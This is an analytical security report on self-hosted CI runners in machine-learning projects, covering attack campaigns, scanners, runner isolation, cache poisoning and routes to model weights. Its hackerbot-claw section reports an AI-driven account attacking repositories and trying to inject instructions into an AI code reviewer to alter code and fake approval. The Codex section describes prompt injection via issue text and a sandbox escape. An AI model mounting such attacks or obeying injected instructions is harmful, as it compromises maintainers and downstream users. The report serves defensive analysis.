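Legit Security, which sells software-security tools, examined the workflow files of 3,106,445 public repositories and found that 43,803, or 1.4%, used self-hosted runners.

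The count covers projects that used self-hosted runners, and many of them may have been safe. An outsider could take over a runner and remain on it only if the machine was still online, accepted jobs from that repository, ran the outsider's job without approval and stayed in service afterwards. Workflow files don't reliably show whether any of these conditions held.

Legit Security did not measure how many of the 43,803 had a permissive approval setting or how many reused their machines, so the number of exposed projects could vary widely. If half had the permissive setting and half, independently, reused their machines, about 11,000 would have had both weaknesses. If each share were a tenth, the number would be about 440.

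The count also misses some self-hosted machines. It covers only GitHub Actions, so it would not include the machines that vLLM connects through Buildkite. It would also miss a runner that none of a project's current workflow files mention, although an outsider who knows or guesses the runner's label can still request it.

Legit Security did not count machine-learning projects separately. The share among them is probably well above 1.4%, since most public repositories don't need a GPU.

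Another survey, *Ambush from All Sides* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2024), gives a rough idea of how often a captured machine would receive something worth stealing. It covered 324,672 GitHub repositories with CI, and about 25% of their pipelines received at least one credential. In the earlier waiting-time model, 5% of jobs were privileged. If 25% were, the average wait on one of the model's 50 machines would fall from 100 hours to 20. Twenty hours is probably too short, because the survey seems to count job tokens as credentials, and some of those can only read a public repository.

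The problem affected more than a few projects. According to Praetorian, Khan and Stawinski's research led to dozens of bug bounty reports and more than $250,000 in rewards. We can't estimate how common the problem was from these figures, because they chose organisations that paid well and used Gato to pick out the vulnerable ones. Khan says that they gained enough access to threaten an organisation's survival in only a minority of cases.

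### What workflow scanners can find

Maintainers can check their workflow files with scanners, programs that flag risky patterns. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) compares nine open-source scanners on 2,722 workflows. The workflows came from 388 popular repositories belonging to nine large technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

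The scanners' 83 rules cover ten kinds of weakness, such as excessive permissions, exposed secrets and unsafe use of pull_request_target. No scanner did well on all ten, and scanners that looked for the same weakness often disagreed. For example, the scanner poutine reported 125 problems with the integrity of files passed between jobs, while zizmor reported 3,620.

To find out how many warnings were correct, the researchers examined 54 of the workflows by hand. They found 448 weaknesses, of which 330 were outside components that the workflow had not fixed to an exact version. Poutine and zizmor both cover seven of the ten kinds, which accounted for 71 of the weaknesses:

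| Scanner | Share of the 71 weaknesses found | Share of its warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| poutine | 11% | 57% |
| zizmor | 59% | 23% |

Zizmor found about 42 of the 71, but a maintainer would have had to check roughly 180 warnings to find them. Poutine found about eight and gave only about 14 warnings. A third scanner, scorecard, was more balanced on the three kinds of weakness that all three tools cover. It found 60% of those weaknesses, and 61% of its warnings were correct.

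These percentages come from a small sample and from companies that probably take more care than most. The scanner versions also dated from June 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

None of the ten kinds of weakness concerns a persistent runner, a machine that a project reuses between jobs. Fares and colleagues compared only tools that read workflow files. They left out a tool that checks run logs, and they excluded Gato-X, an extended version of Gato, because they regarded it as an attack tool. Those are the kinds of tool that could reveal a persistent runner.

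A scanner that reads only workflow files can't find the approval setting, which GitHub stores in the repository or organisation settings. It also can't determine whether the owner rebuilds a machine, since that depends on how an administrator registered the runner and what happens to its disk after each job. Two projects could have identical workflow files even if one destroys its machines after every job and the other has used the same server for a year.

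A scanner can still warn that a job uses a self-hosted runner, and poutine lets a project list the runners it allows. But the scanner checks the project's own workflow files, and a pull request from a fork can include a changed version that specifies a different runner.

Run logs give better evidence of reuse. According to adnanthekhan, a runner is almost always persistent if the log shows the standard checkout step cleaning the repository folder. A runner name that appears in many runs also suggests persistence, while ephemeral runners usually have random characters in their names.

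Scanners are more useful when the mistake is in the workflow file itself. BoostSecurity Labs' *MegaGame10418* reports that on 29 November 2025 the company's automated checks, which use the scanner poutine, found a flaw in a workflow of Trivy, a widely used tool that searches software for known vulnerabilities. Three months later an attacker used the flaw to take over Trivy's repository.

### hackerbot-claw

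The Trivy attack was part of a campaign by a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) traces the account's activity from 21 February to 2 March 2026. The account opened at least 12 pull requests in at least seven repositories, including projects from Microsoft and Datadog.

Sharma gives two different figures for the campaign's success, at least four of seven repositories and at least six. BoostSecurity Labs lists an eighth target and dates the automated attacks to 27 and 28 February.

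The bot exploited several weaknesses, none of which required a persistent runner. At awesome-go, a popular list of software for the Go programming language, a pull_request_target workflow ran the bot's code with a token that had write access. At Akri, a cloud-computing project, anyone could make a workflow run a script from a fork by posting a comment. Workflows at Microsoft and Datadog inserted a branch name or file name into a command, so the bot put its own commands in those names.

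In another repository, the bot altered the instruction file of an AI code reviewer to try to make it change the project's code and post a false approval. The reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised both attempts and refused.

*hackerbot-claw Operation Review* (Genkin, 2026) reports that the bot's code ran on GitHub-hosted machines. Those machines are ephemeral, but that did not help because the vulnerable workflows exposed their credentials to the bot's code during the same job.

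Trivy suffered the most damage. The attacker stole a personal access token and used it to make the repository private, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious file through Trivy's code editor extension. Sharma places the theft on 28 February. BoostSecurity Labs thinks another account, MegaGame10418, probably obtained the token a day earlier. A Trivy maintainer believed both accounts belonged to the same attacker.

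The attacker's motive is unclear. The account asked for cryptocurrency donations, and a message left in Trivy's repository presented the attack as a favour that had got a dangerous token revoked.

### prt-scan

A second automated campaign began on 11 March. *Six Accounts, One Actor*, an investigation by the cloud-security company Wiz, connects six accounts that together had opened well over 500 malicious pull requests by 3 April. One account opened more than 475 of them in 26 hours, apparently using AI to adapt the code to each project.

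The prt-scan campaign looked for workflows that used pull_request_target. Its targets included SageMaker Core, a library for Amazon's machine-learning service, according to SafeDep's *prt-scan*. Wiz analysed more than 450 of the attempts and found that fewer than 10% succeeded, mostly against small hobby projects. The attacker still published harmful versions of two npm packages.

Wiz says approval requirements for first-time contributors helped protect larger projects, including the AI company Jina AI's. But GitHub's built-in approval setting does not hold pull_request_target workflows for approval, so Wiz may mean checks that the projects wrote into their own workflows.

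One part of the attacker's program ran in the background for ten minutes and searched the memory of other programs for passwords, similar to the wait on PyTorch's test machine. In one case it found an AWS secret key that a later step of the same job had loaded. Wiz says this part rarely works because it needs shared runners. It would have been more dangerous on a persistent runner, where it could also have captured secrets from other jobs.

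The program also tried to get cloud credentials from metadata services. Some self-hosted runners have instance roles that jobs can use, so Wiz's claim that this is bound to fail on self-hosted runners is too general. The attempts may have failed because most of the targets did not run their jobs on machines with such roles.

### Mass planting of workflows

In autumn 2026, attackers used stolen GitHub credentials to add their own workflows to many repositories. GitHub attributed these changes to the account owners, so the approval setting for fork pull requests didn't apply.

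The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) collects findings from several investigators on a campaign called GhostAction. StepSecurity found that the attacker used one maintainer's account to add a workflow to 318 repositories in 16 minutes. The workflow had the name of a security check, but it sent the repository's secrets to the attacker and searched the project's code and history for passwords left there by mistake. The attacker most likely got the maintainers' access tokens from earlier leaks.

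Socket's headline for the October wave, *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026), gives a lower count than The Hacker News, which cites Socket for more than 500 accounts and tens of thousands of repositories. The larger figure may come from an update. It counts the repositories that received the workflow, some of which may have had no secrets to steal.

A related campaign shows how much the outcome can differ between public and private repositories. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Gheist*, recovered more than 13,500 branches that an attacker had planted since mid-September using over 850 compromised accounts. In public repositories, GitHub's hold on suspicious workflow runs had been blocking the attack. IntelFusions' *Hackers plant secret-dumping code in 13,500 GitHub branches* (2026) dates the hold to 28 July. *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token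 campaign* (Zorz, 2026) points out that the hold does not cover private repositories. The attacker did steal secrets from those.

The campaign that began on 10 November and erased its workflow runs also used compromised accounts. Aikido reported its scale in *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories*. According to StepSecurity, the attackers used the accounts to open harmless-looking pull requests before pushing their script directly to the main branches.

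Ephemeral runners would not have stopped these thefts, because the planted workflows received the secrets as soon as they ran. The attackers could also have used the stolen accounts to reach self-hosted machines, since anyone with write access can normally send those machines a job. The investigators' reports don't describe the attackers doing this, and the attackers had little need to when they could get the secrets immediately.

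### Whether criminals use persistent runners

No criminal in these campaigns is confirmed to have waited on a project's test machine for a later job. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) attributes three of the best-known recent attacks to an unsafe pull_request_target workflow, untrusted input and stolen credentials. Legit Security lists a case involving a self-hosted runner as exploitation in the wild, but the example comes from the security researcher RyotaK.

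Attackers have practical reasons to prefer the other methods. The default approval setting requires them to get a change merged first, and Khan attacked GitHub three days after submitting the typo fix. An attacker may then have to wait for a useful job. With a stolen token, an attacker can search hundreds of repositories in minutes, including the great majority that have no self-hosted runner.

A persistent runner is more attractive to an attacker targeting a single project. Such an attack would also be harder to discover. Investigators found the mass campaigns because the attackers left thousands of similar public branches and pull requests, whereas an intruder on one machine could delete the few records of the original job. GitHub didn't notice Khan's agents on its own machines, so the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that criminals don't use this route.

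The response to the mass campaigns could leave this route open. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an Open Source Security Foundation advisory about hackerbot-claw, recommends pull_request over pull_request_target because pull_request runs with an unprivileged token. It also recommends maintainer approval for outside contributors, but it does not mention reused runners. A project that only switches to pull_request would still be exposed if it tests outside contributions on a persistent GPU server.

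## Ways of isolating runners and what each leaves shared

A project that has to test strangers' code on its own GPUs can limit the damage by isolating its jobs from one another, but people use "isolated" for different arrangements. For example, a project might create a new container for every job, which gets rid of leftover files, but still run all the containers on one server, where they share cloud permissions and a cache of compiled code.

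### Five lines of isolation

An owner can check a design along five separate lines:

| Line | What to check | What can pass between jobs that share it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Does a later job use the same machine? | Background processes and altered files |
| Host | Do jobs use the same kernel? | Control of the whole machine, if the kernel has a flaw |
| Identity | Do jobs have the same credentials or cloud role? | The power to change the same repositories and storage |
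| Network | Which other computers can a job reach? | Attacks on other runners and internal services |
| Stored data | Do jobs read caches, images or files that other jobs can write? | Altered code |

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and keeps programs out of each other's memory, so anyone who takes over the kernel controls everything on the machine.

"Ephemeral" describes only how long a runner lasts. VEXXHOST, a cloud company, advises projects with ephemeral runners to also give outside contributors' jobs different credentials and network access from release jobs.

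A persistent machine can also do well on the other four lines. If a server runs only tests from forks, has no cloud role, receives no secrets and can't connect to anything important, an intruder could stay for months and gain little beyond being able to interfere with tests.

A runner's settings can mislead even about isolation between jobs, since a runner in GitHub's ephemeral mode isn't really ephemeral if its host stays in use with the same disk. GitHub's "just-in-time" runners, which connect using a single-job configuration, have the same limitation. Wang notes in *Self-hosted GitHub Actions runners* that owners who reuse hardware for them still need a way to clean it each time.

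Company guidance sometimes combines several ways of isolating runners without naming them. Equinor's *GitHub Actions and Self-Hosted Runners*, written for the Norwegian energy company's developers, recommends machines that don't persist, calls for dedicated hosts and allows only one job at a time on each runner. It also forbids self-hosted runners for public repositories, which avoids the hardest case.

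### Cleaning a machine between jobs

The simplest design keeps the machine and runs a cleaning script after each job. The script might delete the working folder, stop stray processes and remove old containers. An intruder can reach the next job by leaving something in a place the script doesn't clean, without having to break through any boundary. With root access, the intruder could also change the script.

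Running a cleanup script between jobs takes little time and leaves the caches on disk for the next job. This is reasonable for code from a company's own staff, where the main danger is an accident. It offers weak protection against a stranger who has read the script, which may well be public in an open-source project.

Restoring the entire disk from a trusted copy before each job is safer but keeps the server out of use for longer.

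### Containers and Kubernetes pods

A container gives each job a new file system and its own list of processes, and the owner can delete both when the job ends. The container usually starts within seconds if its image is already on the machine. OWASP gives container-based runners as an example of ephemeral runners.

Containers on the same host still share its kernel, its stored images and any common cache folders. To reach another job, an intruder has to find a flaw in the kernel or the container software, or use a permission that the owner shouldn't have granted. Such permissions are common in CI because many tests build container images, and the easiest way to allow this is to let the test control the host's Docker service. An intruder can use that permission to gain root access to the host, as Praetorian did on its client's runner.

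Kubernetes automates the same approach across many machines. Wang describes Actions Runner Controller (ARC), the software that GitHub supports for this purpose. When a job arrives, ARC requests a single-job configuration from GitHub, creates a pod to run the job, and deletes the pod afterwards. The node keeps running between jobs and may run several pods at once, so jobs in separate pods can still share a host.

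Pods in a cluster can also normally connect to one another unless the owner adds network rules. Wang recommends blocking all connections except those a build needs, and blocking the metadata service explicitly.

ARC needs its own GitHub credential to create runners, and the owner stores it in the cluster. Running ARC on different nodes from the tests is sensible because an intruder who breaks out of a test pod may otherwise find this credential on the same machine and use it to interfere with the whole fleet.

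How long a pod takes to start depends mostly on whether a suitable node is already running. Johnson's *Production-Ready GPU Inference Autoscaling on EKS with Karpenter, KEDA, and Dragonfly* reports 84 seconds for a cold start of a GPU pod on Amazon's Kubernetes service and 7 seconds for a warm one. These figures are for a small model-serving image. PyTorch's test images are probably much larger and would take longer to download.

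A cluster's owner also has to update Kubernetes and ARC, rebuild the runner image and replace credentials. These tasks are real, and a small open-source project may have nobody to do them, though Wang's company, Tenki, sells an alternative and so has a reason to emphasise them.

### A virtual machine for each job

Each virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor divides the physical computer among them. The owner can create a virtual machine for each job and destroy it afterwards, as GitHub does for its hosted runners. A job that gains root access controls only its own virtual machine, and has to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor as well to reach a job in another. Researchers find such flaws, but cloud providers rely on the same boundary to separate customers who don't trust each other, so it gets far more scrutiny than most CI configurations.

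Tenki starts a new virtual machine for every job in about 15 seconds on average, according to Wang. It doesn't offer GPUs, so a project like PyTorch could use it for compiling and CPU tests but not for the GPU tests that led it to self-host.

Lightweight virtual machines start faster than ordinary ones because they leave out most of the virtual hardware. Amazon's engineers reported in 2020 that Firecracker, their software for running such machines, could start a program in a new machine within 125 milliseconds and used less than 5 MB of extra memory per machine. Having fewer virtual devices also gives an attacker fewer targets in the hypervisor.

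Firecracker microVMs are a good choice for short CPU jobs, but Amazon built Firecracker for web services that don't need a GPU. Other lightweight systems, such as Kata Containers, can attach one, but doing so loses some of the simplicity.

Running each job in a new virtual machine separates it from earlier and later jobs and from the host. The owner still has to isolate the role, network access and cache, because each new machine can start with the same ones as the last. A compromised starting image could also affect every machine created from it, which is why Khan's access to GitHub's runner-images repository was so serious.

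### What the start-up time costs

Suppose a machine takes s seconds to prepare and then runs a job for d seconds. If it can do nothing else while it prepares, the share of its time that the project loses is:

f = s / (s + d)

| Preparation time | Lost with 5-minute jobs | Lost with 60-minute jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds (Johnson's warm pod) | 2% | 0.2% |
| 15 seconds (Tenki's virtual machine) | 5% | 0.4% |
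| 84 seconds (Johnson's cold pod) | 22% | 2% |
| 20 minutes (assumed, to restore a physical server) | 80% | 25% |

Preparing a fresh runner takes so little time compared with an hour-long test on a cloud machine that it is a poor reason to reuse one, but it could take up most of the day on a physical server that runs short tests. An owner could avoid the delay by keeping spare machines ready, but may have no spare eight-GPU servers.

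The formula leaves out the time a clean machine spends downloading model weights or compiling code that a reused machine would already have. A shared cache saves much of that time, but it also lets jobs on separate machines affect each other.

### What GPUs complicate

In an ordinary container, a test uses the GPU through a driver in the host's kernel, which all the containers on that machine share. GPU drivers are large and complicated, so malicious code in a container with GPU access has more kernel code to attack than it would in a container without it.

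A separate program also has to connect the container to the GPU driver. For NVIDIA cards this is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which has root access to the host while it prepares the container. The security company Wiz found two flaws in the toolkit that NVIDIA has since fixed. CVE-2024-0132, fixed in September 2024, let a specially made container image access the host's files. CVE-2025-23266, fixed in July 2025, let an image run code on the host as root.

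The attacker needs the host to start an image the attacker has prepared. A project that lets a pull request choose or build its own test image is therefore more exposed to such flaws than one that runs every test in an image from its main branch.

"GPU passthrough" can refer to two arrangements with different isolation boundaries. Red Hat's *[PyTorch][Upstream CI] Implement Test Infrastructure with Self-Hosted Runner* describes a machine with an NVIDIA H200 that tests PyTorch in containers using Podman, an alternative to Docker. Passthrough there probably means the container can use the GPU through the host's driver.

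With passthrough, the hypervisor gives one virtual machine direct control of a GPU. The driver runs in that machine's own kernel, so an intruder who exploits a flaw in it doesn't gain control of the host. The host needs special hardware to keep the GPU from reading other machines' memory, and no other job can use the GPU until the virtual machine releases it. An owner who wants this protection for a test of eight linked GPUs has to dedicate all eight to one job.

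NVIDIA's multi-instance GPU (MIG) divides a card into slices, each with its own memory and processing units. This makes better use of the card, and vLLM uses it to divide an H200 into 18 GB slices. Jobs in different slices shouldn't be able to read each other's GPU memory, but if they run in containers, they still share the host's kernel and driver.

Data can also stay in a GPU after a program finishes. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits showed that a program on some AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs could read data that another program had left in a small, fast memory on the chip. The researchers used this to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. They did not find the flaw on the NVIDIA cards they tested. Leftover data hardly matters for public tests of public code, but it would matter if a company lent a card to an open-source project by day and ran an unreleased model on it at night.

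Physical servers can't be destroyed after each job. Their network cards, GPUs and remote-management controllers contain firmware, built-in software that remains when the owner reinstalls the disk. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium rented a physical server from IBM's cloud, altered the firmware of its management controller, and returned the server. When Eclypsium rented the same server again, the altered firmware was still there. IBM responded by reinstalling that firmware before passing a server to another customer.

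An intruder usually needs root access to the physical machine to tamper with its firmware, and newer GPUs generally accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. None of the runner intrusions described so far involved firmware, and an intruder who can steal a token instead is unlikely to attack it. Still, an owner who moves a server from public testing to private work should reinstall the firmware as well as reimage the disk.

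### How a cache connects fresh machines

Jobs can use GitHub's cache service to avoid repeating work. One job saves a folder, such as a set of downloaded packages, under a name. A later job looks for the same name and copies the folder onto its own machine. The folder stays in GitHub's storage between the two jobs, so the later one may run code that the earlier one altered, even if each runs on a new virtual machine. Security researchers call this cache poisoning.

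GitHub limits which jobs can read a given cache entry. An ordinary pull_request job can save entries, but jobs on the main branch don't use them. To reach those jobs through the cache, an intruder generally has to run code in a workflow that writes to the main branch's cache, for example through an unsafe pull_request_target workflow.

In *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024), Khan describes how he poisoned the cache of Angular, Google's framework for web applications, and proved that this gave access to the keys for deploying the project's website. According to Houwing, the research showed that a workflow with a read-only job token and no secrets could be enough for such an attack. Jobs use a separate credential for the cache, so restricting the job token does not protect the cache.

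In December 2024, attackers used a poisoned cache to put cryptocurrency-mining software into Ultralytics, a popular Python library for computer vision. Houwing describes how they opened a pull request whose branch name contained a command, which one of the project's workflows ran. This let them alter the cache. The project's release workflow later restored the altered files and built them into two releases.

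The attackers didn't need a persistent runner, and they didn't have to steal a publishing credential for these releases because the genuine release job published the harmful package. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reports that they then published two more versions with an old PyPI token that the workflow could still read. The token was probably left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing, PyPI's form of identity federation. PyPI removed four versions in total.

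PyPI keeps signed records, called attestations, of which workflow built a package. Investigators used these to establish quickly that the first two versions had come from the real workflow, so they could concentrate on the source code and the build. The later two had no attestations, which pointed to a stolen token. But a user who checked only for valid attestations would have accepted the first two versions, even though the workflow had used poisoned files to build them.

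The same thing happened on a larger scale to TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, in May 2026. According to *The TanStack Supply Chain Attack* (2026), a pull request used a pull_request_target workflow to put 1.1 GB of altered packages into the cache. When the release workflow loaded them, the attacker's program took the job's identity token from memory and published infected packages with valid attestations. The program then looked for other packages by the same maintainers to infect.

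Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an npm package with millions of downloads a month. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) starts from a workflow that used Codex itself to suggest labels for new issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone can post. The workflow included each issue's text in the agent's instructions, so a stranger could try to give the agent orders.

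Antipov (2026) explains the rest of the chain in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*. After escaping the agent's sandbox (the restrictions on what it could run and reach), the researchers took credentials from the runner's memory. An attacker could use these to poison the cache for a build workflow with more permissions. That workflow would restore and run an altered file. Further steps, including a maintainer deleting a fake release, could give the attacker the right to publish the npm package.

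The cache connected a labelling job, which almost nobody would consider sensitive, to a build job that was sensitive. The attack would have worked the same way even if each job had run on its own machine.

Worty and Madder write that they gained control over the real Codex package's publishing pipeline, but Antipov's account supports only the narrower conclusion that they ran commands and took tokens in their own test environment. They did not show that they could release an altered version of Codex, and they tested the sandbox escape with a looser setting than the read-only one in OpenAI's public configuration. OpenAI fixed the workflow by replacing the agent with a call to a model that can't run commands. There is no evidence that anyone tampered with the package.

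GitHub changed the rules for such workflows in June, which may also have blocked the cache step before the research appeared. Antipov notes that the attack therefore depends on the workflow's exact permissions. Worty and Madder began working together about six months before they published, so they may have planned the step under the old rules. The research is good evidence that a cache can link jobs that seem unrelated, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's releases were in danger in November.

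### Closing the link between jobs

GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes the June change. When a workflow runs on an event that someone outside the project can trigger, such as pull_request_target or a comment on an issue, it can now read the default branch's cache but not write to it. Projects get this protection automatically. In July GitHub described cache poisoning as a common way for attackers to move from a minor flaw to release credentials.

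Jobs that start on a push, on a schedule or by hand can still write to the cache, so an infected package that runs in an ordinary main-branch test can poison it for a release job. *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* had described this route two years earlier. Someone who pushes code from a stolen account can also poison the cache. A project can now reduce this risk with GitHub's cache-mode setting, which can limit a single workflow or job to the cache access it needs.

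GitHub's rules also apply only to its own cache service. They don't protect a folder on a persistent runner's disk or a cache a project keeps in its own cloud storage.

OWASP and PyPI advise against shared caches in release builds. This is stricter than vLLM's rule, which keeps code from forks out of the shared cache but could still let in a harmful dependency from a main-branch build. A release build without a cache avoids that route but takes longer, which most projects can accept because they release far less often than they test. It still has to download its dependencies, so PyPI also recommends pinning each one to an exact version and checking its hash.

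### PyTorch's published rules

PyTorch's CI rules combine most of these measures. The maintainers added them to the project's security policy after the 2023 intrusion, probably in mid-2024, and the copy that came with version 2.6 in January 2025 has the same wording. They treat tests and releases very differently:

| Line | Test jobs | Release builds |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Some machines take jobs from unrelated pull requests | A new machine for each build |
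| Host | No rule | A cloud machine reserved for the build |
| Identity | No reliance on repository secrets | Uploads only from protected branches; final publishing credentials kept out of GitHub |
| Network | No rule | No rule |
| Stored data | A shared cache of compiled code; published Docker images can't change | No shared cache and no reuse of earlier builds |

This division is sensible for a project short of GPUs, because it limits clean machines and slow builds to the few jobs whose output reaches users. PyTorch acknowledges that release builds are much slower without the cache.

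It also states that its cache of compiled code can't be trusted. Anything a test build produces may contain altered code, so the rules forbid publishing it or running it anywhere with access to sensitive information. This is hard to enforce because the files usually remain available for about two weeks after a pull request closes, and a developer who wants to try a new feature could easily download one to a laptop that holds passwords.

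The rule about images makes PyTorch's Docker tags immutable, meaning that once an image is published under a tag, nobody can put a different image under it. This prevents a harmful pull request from replacing an image that PyTorch has already published. But if an intruder could publish a harmful image first, the rule would preserve it.

Keeping the final publishing credentials out of GitHub is probably the strongest of the rules. Someone who controlled every runner and could read every repository secret still could not publish a package to PyPI as PyTorch, because a maintainer does that by hand. npm has offered something similar since May 2026, when GitHub added an option to hold new packages until a maintainer approves them with a second login factor. In both cases, the maintainer decides whether a package is published but may not notice that it was altered during the build.

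The rules are weaker on identity in test jobs, where they set no limit on the permissions of job tokens. Khan and Stawinski had used such tokens to reach secrets on an ephemeral machine. PyTorch may have restricted these tokens in its workflow files or settings, but someone who copied only the published rules into another project would leave it open to the same attack.

The rules also don't cover the cloud roles of test machines or which computers those machines can reach, and they don't protect the test results. An intruder on a reused runner could make a failing test appear to pass, and a reviewer might then approve code that should have been rejected.

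### How PyTorch's newer machines change this

By May 2026, PyTorch's infrastructure no longer matched some details of these rules. The move to containers on Kubernetes improves the time line, but according to the project's migration guide, the newer jobs take their images from GitHub's container registry instead of Amazon's. The rule on immutable tags was specifically about Amazon's registry.

PyTorch's new image names include a fingerprint of the folder that holds the image's build instructions, so that a job doesn't pick up an outdated image by mistake. The fingerprint doesn't stop someone with write access to the registry from replacing the image, so PyTorch would need an equivalent restriction on the registry to keep its earlier protection.

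The migration also changes which AWS role a job uses. In the guide's example, the old job used a role whose name indicates read-only access to storage and images. On the new cluster, the standard set-up step uses a single role of its own. The guide doesn't list that role's permissions, so it is unclear whether the change gives some jobs more access than they need.

PyTorch's plan to use several clouds could help isolate its runners. The PyTorch Foundation notes that several CI jobs assume a particular cloud's services and credentials, and its working group wants to remove these assumptions. Tests that don't need an AWS credential can then run on machines without one. The group has also drafted guidelines for securing the machines that run jobs, which will matter more as the fleet adds hardware from owners with different security practices.

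The relay that lets outside projects test PyTorch's pull requests provides more isolation than any of the runner designs, because the tests use the outside project's machines, credentials and network. PyTorch checks a signed statement of identity before it accepts the result. An intruder on one of those machines gets no PyTorch credential and no access to PyTorch's runners.

The risk moves to the outside project, which now runs a stranger's code on its own hardware and has to isolate it. PyTorch also has to trust the test results that project reports. A failed outside result doesn't currently block a merge, but the design reserves a higher level at which it would. At that level, someone who took over the outside project's test machine could hold up changes to PyTorch but not publish any.

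## Routes from a test machine to training clusters and weights

There is no public case of anyone taking model weights through a public repository's runner. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights by any route as of December 2025. The accounts of the 2026 campaigns described earlier don't report one either.

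*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably two. Meta and Mistral had already given outsiders copies of the models that leaked, so neither leak required breaking into a training cluster. A company might fail to notice a theft or decide not to announce it.

A machine that tests a public project normally holds no private weights. To reach a training cluster from it, an intruder needs a credential that works in both places (identity), a connection between them (network), or a file that training machines will later install (software). In the table, "demonstrated" means someone has shown the link in practice, though not all the way to private weights. "Plausible" means ordinary configurations would allow the link.

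| Route | Demonstrated | Plausible from configuration | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A credential from a public AI project opened private storage | A runner's role or a captured key also covers training storage | Whether any public runner has had access to a leading developer's weights |
| Network | A public project's test server belonged to a corporate domain; attackers ran code on exposed AI clusters | A test server can contact a training job on the same internal network | Whether any public runner has been able to do so |
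| Software | Altered packages stole data from the machines that installed them | A training cluster installs such a package | Whether one has run on a machine with private weights |

### Identity: a credential that works in both places

The most direct link is a credential that can read the storage where a company keeps its weights. Training jobs regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't waste the whole run. An intruder who can read this storage could therefore take an unfinished model as well as a finished one.

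A credential that can start training jobs can be just as dangerous as one that can read the stored weights directly. A training job usually gets its own permissions to read data and save checkpoints, and an intruder who can submit a job may be able to use those permissions to copy the weights.

The credential an attacker takes from the runner could be its instance role, a key left on its disk or a secret captured from a later job. The keys Khan and Stawinski stole gave them write access to PyTorch's release storage, but the files they identified there were public software.

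In September 2023 it emerged that Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, a case that RAND cites. They had put a storage link in a public GitHub repository so that people could download open-source models, but the link gave access to the whole storage account, including backups of employees' computers. No runner was involved, but a CI job's credential could also grant too much access if a company keeps public and private files in one account.

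Attackers now collect CI credentials in bulk. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) reports that the stealer ran in at least 1,806 repositories. An attacker who steals secrets on that scale can try them all without knowing in advance which ones give access to something valuable.

Putting public runners and training systems in separate cloud accounts breaks this route. On AWS, a role in one account can't read storage in another unless the storage's owner allows it. If an administrator mistakenly lets the test runners read every bucket, this exposes only the buckets in the test account, whereas in a shared account it could expose the checkpoints too.

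Exceptions can undo this separation. For example, a company might let its test account write to the container registry that training machines use. Owners therefore need to check both what the runner's role permits and which outside accounts the training account trusts.

PyTorch's CI may have become somewhat more separate from the cloud accounts of Meta and other members when it moved to the Linux Foundation in 2024. A credential for the foundation's cloud account should not give access to a member's account by default. But a member that lends a machine could still attach a role from its own account to it.

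### Network: why reaching a training job can mean running code on it

A runner on the same internal network as a training cluster may not need a credential to access it. Large models don't fit on one GPU, so developers divide the training among many machines that constantly exchange results. PyTorch's package for this is torch.distributed. Its TCPStore component helps the machines find each other and share settings, c10d combines their results, and RPC (remote procedure call) lets one machine run a function on another.

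PyTorch warns in its security policy that, for performance reasons, the components of PyTorch Distributed have no authorization and send messages unencrypted. They accept connections from anywhere and "execute the workload sent without performing ..." Anyone with access to the network can therefore run any code with the privileges of the user who started the PyTorch program.

A vulnerability report covered by SecurityWeek describes how an intruder on a worker machine could use RPC to run code on the master, the machine that coordinates the job. The worker packs a Python function into a message and sends it to the master, which unpacks and runs the function without checking what it does. The function would normally be part of the training calculation, but an intruder could send one that copies files.

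OSV (2024), a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists another report of code execution through RPC and notes that multiple parties dispute it because the behavior is intended. Those parties accept that the code runs but don't consider it a flaw. PyTorch designed these features for internal networks and leaves it to the owner to keep strangers out.

Owners can't count on an update to solve this. OSV marks that report as fixed in version 2.5.0, but the policy that came with version 2.6 still contains the general warning.

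A training process is also an unusually good place to steal weights from, because it has at least part of the model in memory and often has permission to read and write checkpoints. Someone who could intercept the unencrypted traffic might learn about the model without running any code.

This route requires a running training job and a network that lets the test machine connect to it. Jobs that don't use RPC may offer fewer ways in, though PyTorch's warning covers all its distributed features. An intruder on a persistent runner can wait for a suitable job, and large training runs can last for months.

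There is evidence for each half of this route separately. The DeepSpeed server shows that a public project's test machine can be inside a corporate network. The ShadowRay attacks, which RAND cites, are evidence for the other half. The attackers ran code on clusters that used Ray, a system for spreading Python programs over many machines. In March 2024 the security company Oligo described the attacks as the first known campaign against AI workloads. Ray accepted work from anyone who could connect, which its developers considered intended behavior. The victims had left their clusters open to the internet, so the attackers didn't need to go through a test machine.

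Nobody has publicly shown a runner that could contact a live training job. But projects that borrow hardware, such as vLLM, may be unable to rule it out because they may not know what else their partners' machines can reach. If a company lent a server from its training cluster and left it on the cluster's network, a stranger's test could run on the same network as private training jobs.

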